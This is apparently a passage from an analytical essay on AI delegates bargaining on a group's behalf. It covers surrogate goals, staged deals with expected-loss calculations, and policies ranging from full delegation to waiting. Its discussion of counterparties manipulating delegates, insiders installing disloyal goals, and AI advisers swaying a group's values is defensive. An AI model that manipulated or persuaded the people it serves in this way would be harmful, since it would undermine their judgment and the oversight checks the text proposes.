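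DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a possible defence called a surrogate goal. A group that cares about animals could build a delegate that treats the deletion of a worthless computer file as slightly worse than harm to animals. Someone who wanted concessions would then threaten to delete the file, and no animal would suffer if they carried out the threat. The delegate would concede as much as it would have to a threat against animals, so the threatener would have no reason to threaten animals instead. The defence may work only if the group adopts it before making other bargaining commitments, and the other side must be able to verify that the delegate has this goal.

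A surrogate goal wouldn't stop the delegate from giving in to threats, so the group could still lose its resources. Installing one also requires changing what the delegate cares about, and anyone with the power to do that could add a disloyal goal instead. A rule that the delegate may never change its goals without human approval would reduce this danger, but DiGiovanni points out that the rule could prevent the delegate from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human is available.

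### Splitting an irreversible deal into stages

A group that can't reverse a deal may still be able to stop it partway through. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the counterparty has found a way to manipulate the delegate, and that the group would lose 100 units of value from a manipulated deal. If the whole deal takes effect at once, the expected loss is 5 units.

Now suppose the two sides carry out the deal in ten equal stages. Each bad stage costs 10, and a check after it has an 80 percent chance of exposing the problem and stopping the deal. The first bad stage always goes ahead, the second goes ahead with probability 0.2, the third with probability 0.2², and so on. The expected loss is

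0.05 × 10 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + ... + 0.2⁹) ≈ 0.63

This is an eighth of the original figure, but it depends on the flaw lasting from stage to stage, the damage showing up quickly, and the stages being equal. The table shows what happens when these assumptions change.

| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Everything at once | 5.00 |
| Ten equal stages, 80% chance of detection after each bad one | 0.63 |
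| The same, but 20% chance of detection | 2.23 |
| 80% chance of detection, but each stage's harm shows only five stages later | 3.12 |
| A separate 5% risk at every stage, with 80% detection | 4.19 |
| Nine trial stages worth 1 each, then a final one worth 91 that the attacker waits for | 4.55 |

With ten equal stages, an attacker gains nothing by behaving well until the end, because by then only one stage is left to take. The danger comes from a stage that matters much more than the others. A community might hand over ten areas of forest of equal size and discover that the last one contained the only route animals use between two habitats. Or the final stage might give the other side a majority on the council that manages all the land. The group should therefore look for the largest loss that any single stage could cause, as well as counting the stages.

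Delayed harm is a particular problem in bargains over values. A species that loses most of its habitat may survive for years before it dies out. If the damage from the first stage appears only after all ten stages are complete, the expected loss returns to 5. A check also can't detect a problem if the counterparty has changed the group's values so much that the group no longer sees the result as harmful.

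False alarms can cancel out the benefit of staging. Suppose a sound deal would bring the group 20, but each check has a 10 percent chance of wrongly stopping it. On average, about 6.5 of the ten stages would go ahead, and the group would miss out on about 7 of the 20. This is more than the 4.4 that staging saves in the original example, so an alarm should pause the deal for investigation instead of ending it automatically.

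Dividing a deal into stages also has mixed effects on trust. Ord explains that people who can check on each other and call off a deal have a reason to keep their promises as long as they expect enough further rounds. But a long deal makes it harder to know what each side would have done without it. A community that pays its neighbour for ten years not to clear a forest may never learn that the neighbour had lost interest in farming after two.

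### Four ways to use AI in the bargain

A group can combine stages with any of the four policies below. The evidence on current AI delegates does not support letting one make the final decision on a large, permanent deal that no court can correct. It does not rule out using AI to explore possible deals, because nothing irreversible happens until someone accepts one.

| Policy | Who makes the final commitment | Main danger |
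|---|---|---|
| Delegate fully | The AI delegate | One successful attack settles the deal |
| Delegate with ratification | The group, after the delegate has negotiated terms | The group approves a bad deal because someone has misled it |
| Use AI only as an adviser | The group's human negotiators | The counterparty or the adviser sways them |
| Wait | Nobody yet | The other side commits first, or a good deal disappears |

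**Full delegation** could make sense if the possible loss is small enough compared with the gain. Let *G* be the gain from a sound deal, *L* the loss from a manipulated one, and *q* the chance of manipulation. Delegating is better on average than having no deal if

*q* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If a sound deal gains the group 50 and a manipulated one loses it 100, delegating is worthwhile on average as long as the chance of manipulation is below one in three. Irreversibility alone is therefore not enough reason to refuse. If the loss would be 10,000, the chance must be below 0.5 percent. Showing that would take about 600 tests without a failure, and a hard cap on the loss would still be a better reason to delegate. A group may also reasonably refuse to risk something it considers sacred, however small the risk or large the gain.

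**Ratification** lets the group tolerate a less reliable delegate. If the group rejects 80 percent of manipulated deals and 5 percent of sound ones, the acceptable risk in the last example rises from about 0.5 to 2.3 percent. The group could test whether it can tell the deals apart this well by holding a rehearsal in which some of the proposed deals are secretly bad. The people who will vote on the real deal should take part, and the simulated counterparty's AI should be allowed to talk to them. If they saw only a clean summary, the rehearsal would miss the kind of influence that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

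Some harm can happen before ratification. A delegate might reveal what the group cares about most, exposing those things to threats, or make a promise that the other side treats as binding. The group should therefore approve in advance what the delegate may disclose, and the mandate should state that nothing binds the group until it votes.

**Using AI only as an adviser** makes most sense when the group is still working out what it values. It is slower than using an AI negotiator, which could also explore many more combinations. Justifying this choice requires evidence that human negotiators with an AI adviser recognise manipulation more often than those without one, and more often than an AI delegate acting alone.

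The adviser could itself change the group's values, since it talks to the group more than anyone else. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies supplying persuasive AI could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If the adviser's maker also has a side deal with the counterparty, the group may never hear the best arguments against the bargain. Using advisers from different companies could help if the group asks each one for the strongest case against the deal before any adviser sees the others' answers.

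**Waiting** is justified when a delay would do little harm and is likely to bring better information or safer tools. The group needs evidence that the other side can't lock in a demand in the meantime, or that an early demand wouldn't force the group to accept worse terms. It should also ask whether the same deal will still be possible later. Forethought points out that a bargain now could satisfy some people with few resources, because they still lack things they want only in limited amounts. Once they are very rich, they may care mostly about getting more of everything, which would make them harder to satisfy.

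DiGiovanni warns that hasty commitments could stop AI systems from using safer ways to bargain later. A group that waits to delegate can publish the minimum it will accept and the things it will never trade, if revealing them doesn't create a new target for threats. It should also decide in advance what would end the wait, such as a test in which its voters reliably reject bad deals or a new agreement that gives a court power over both sides.
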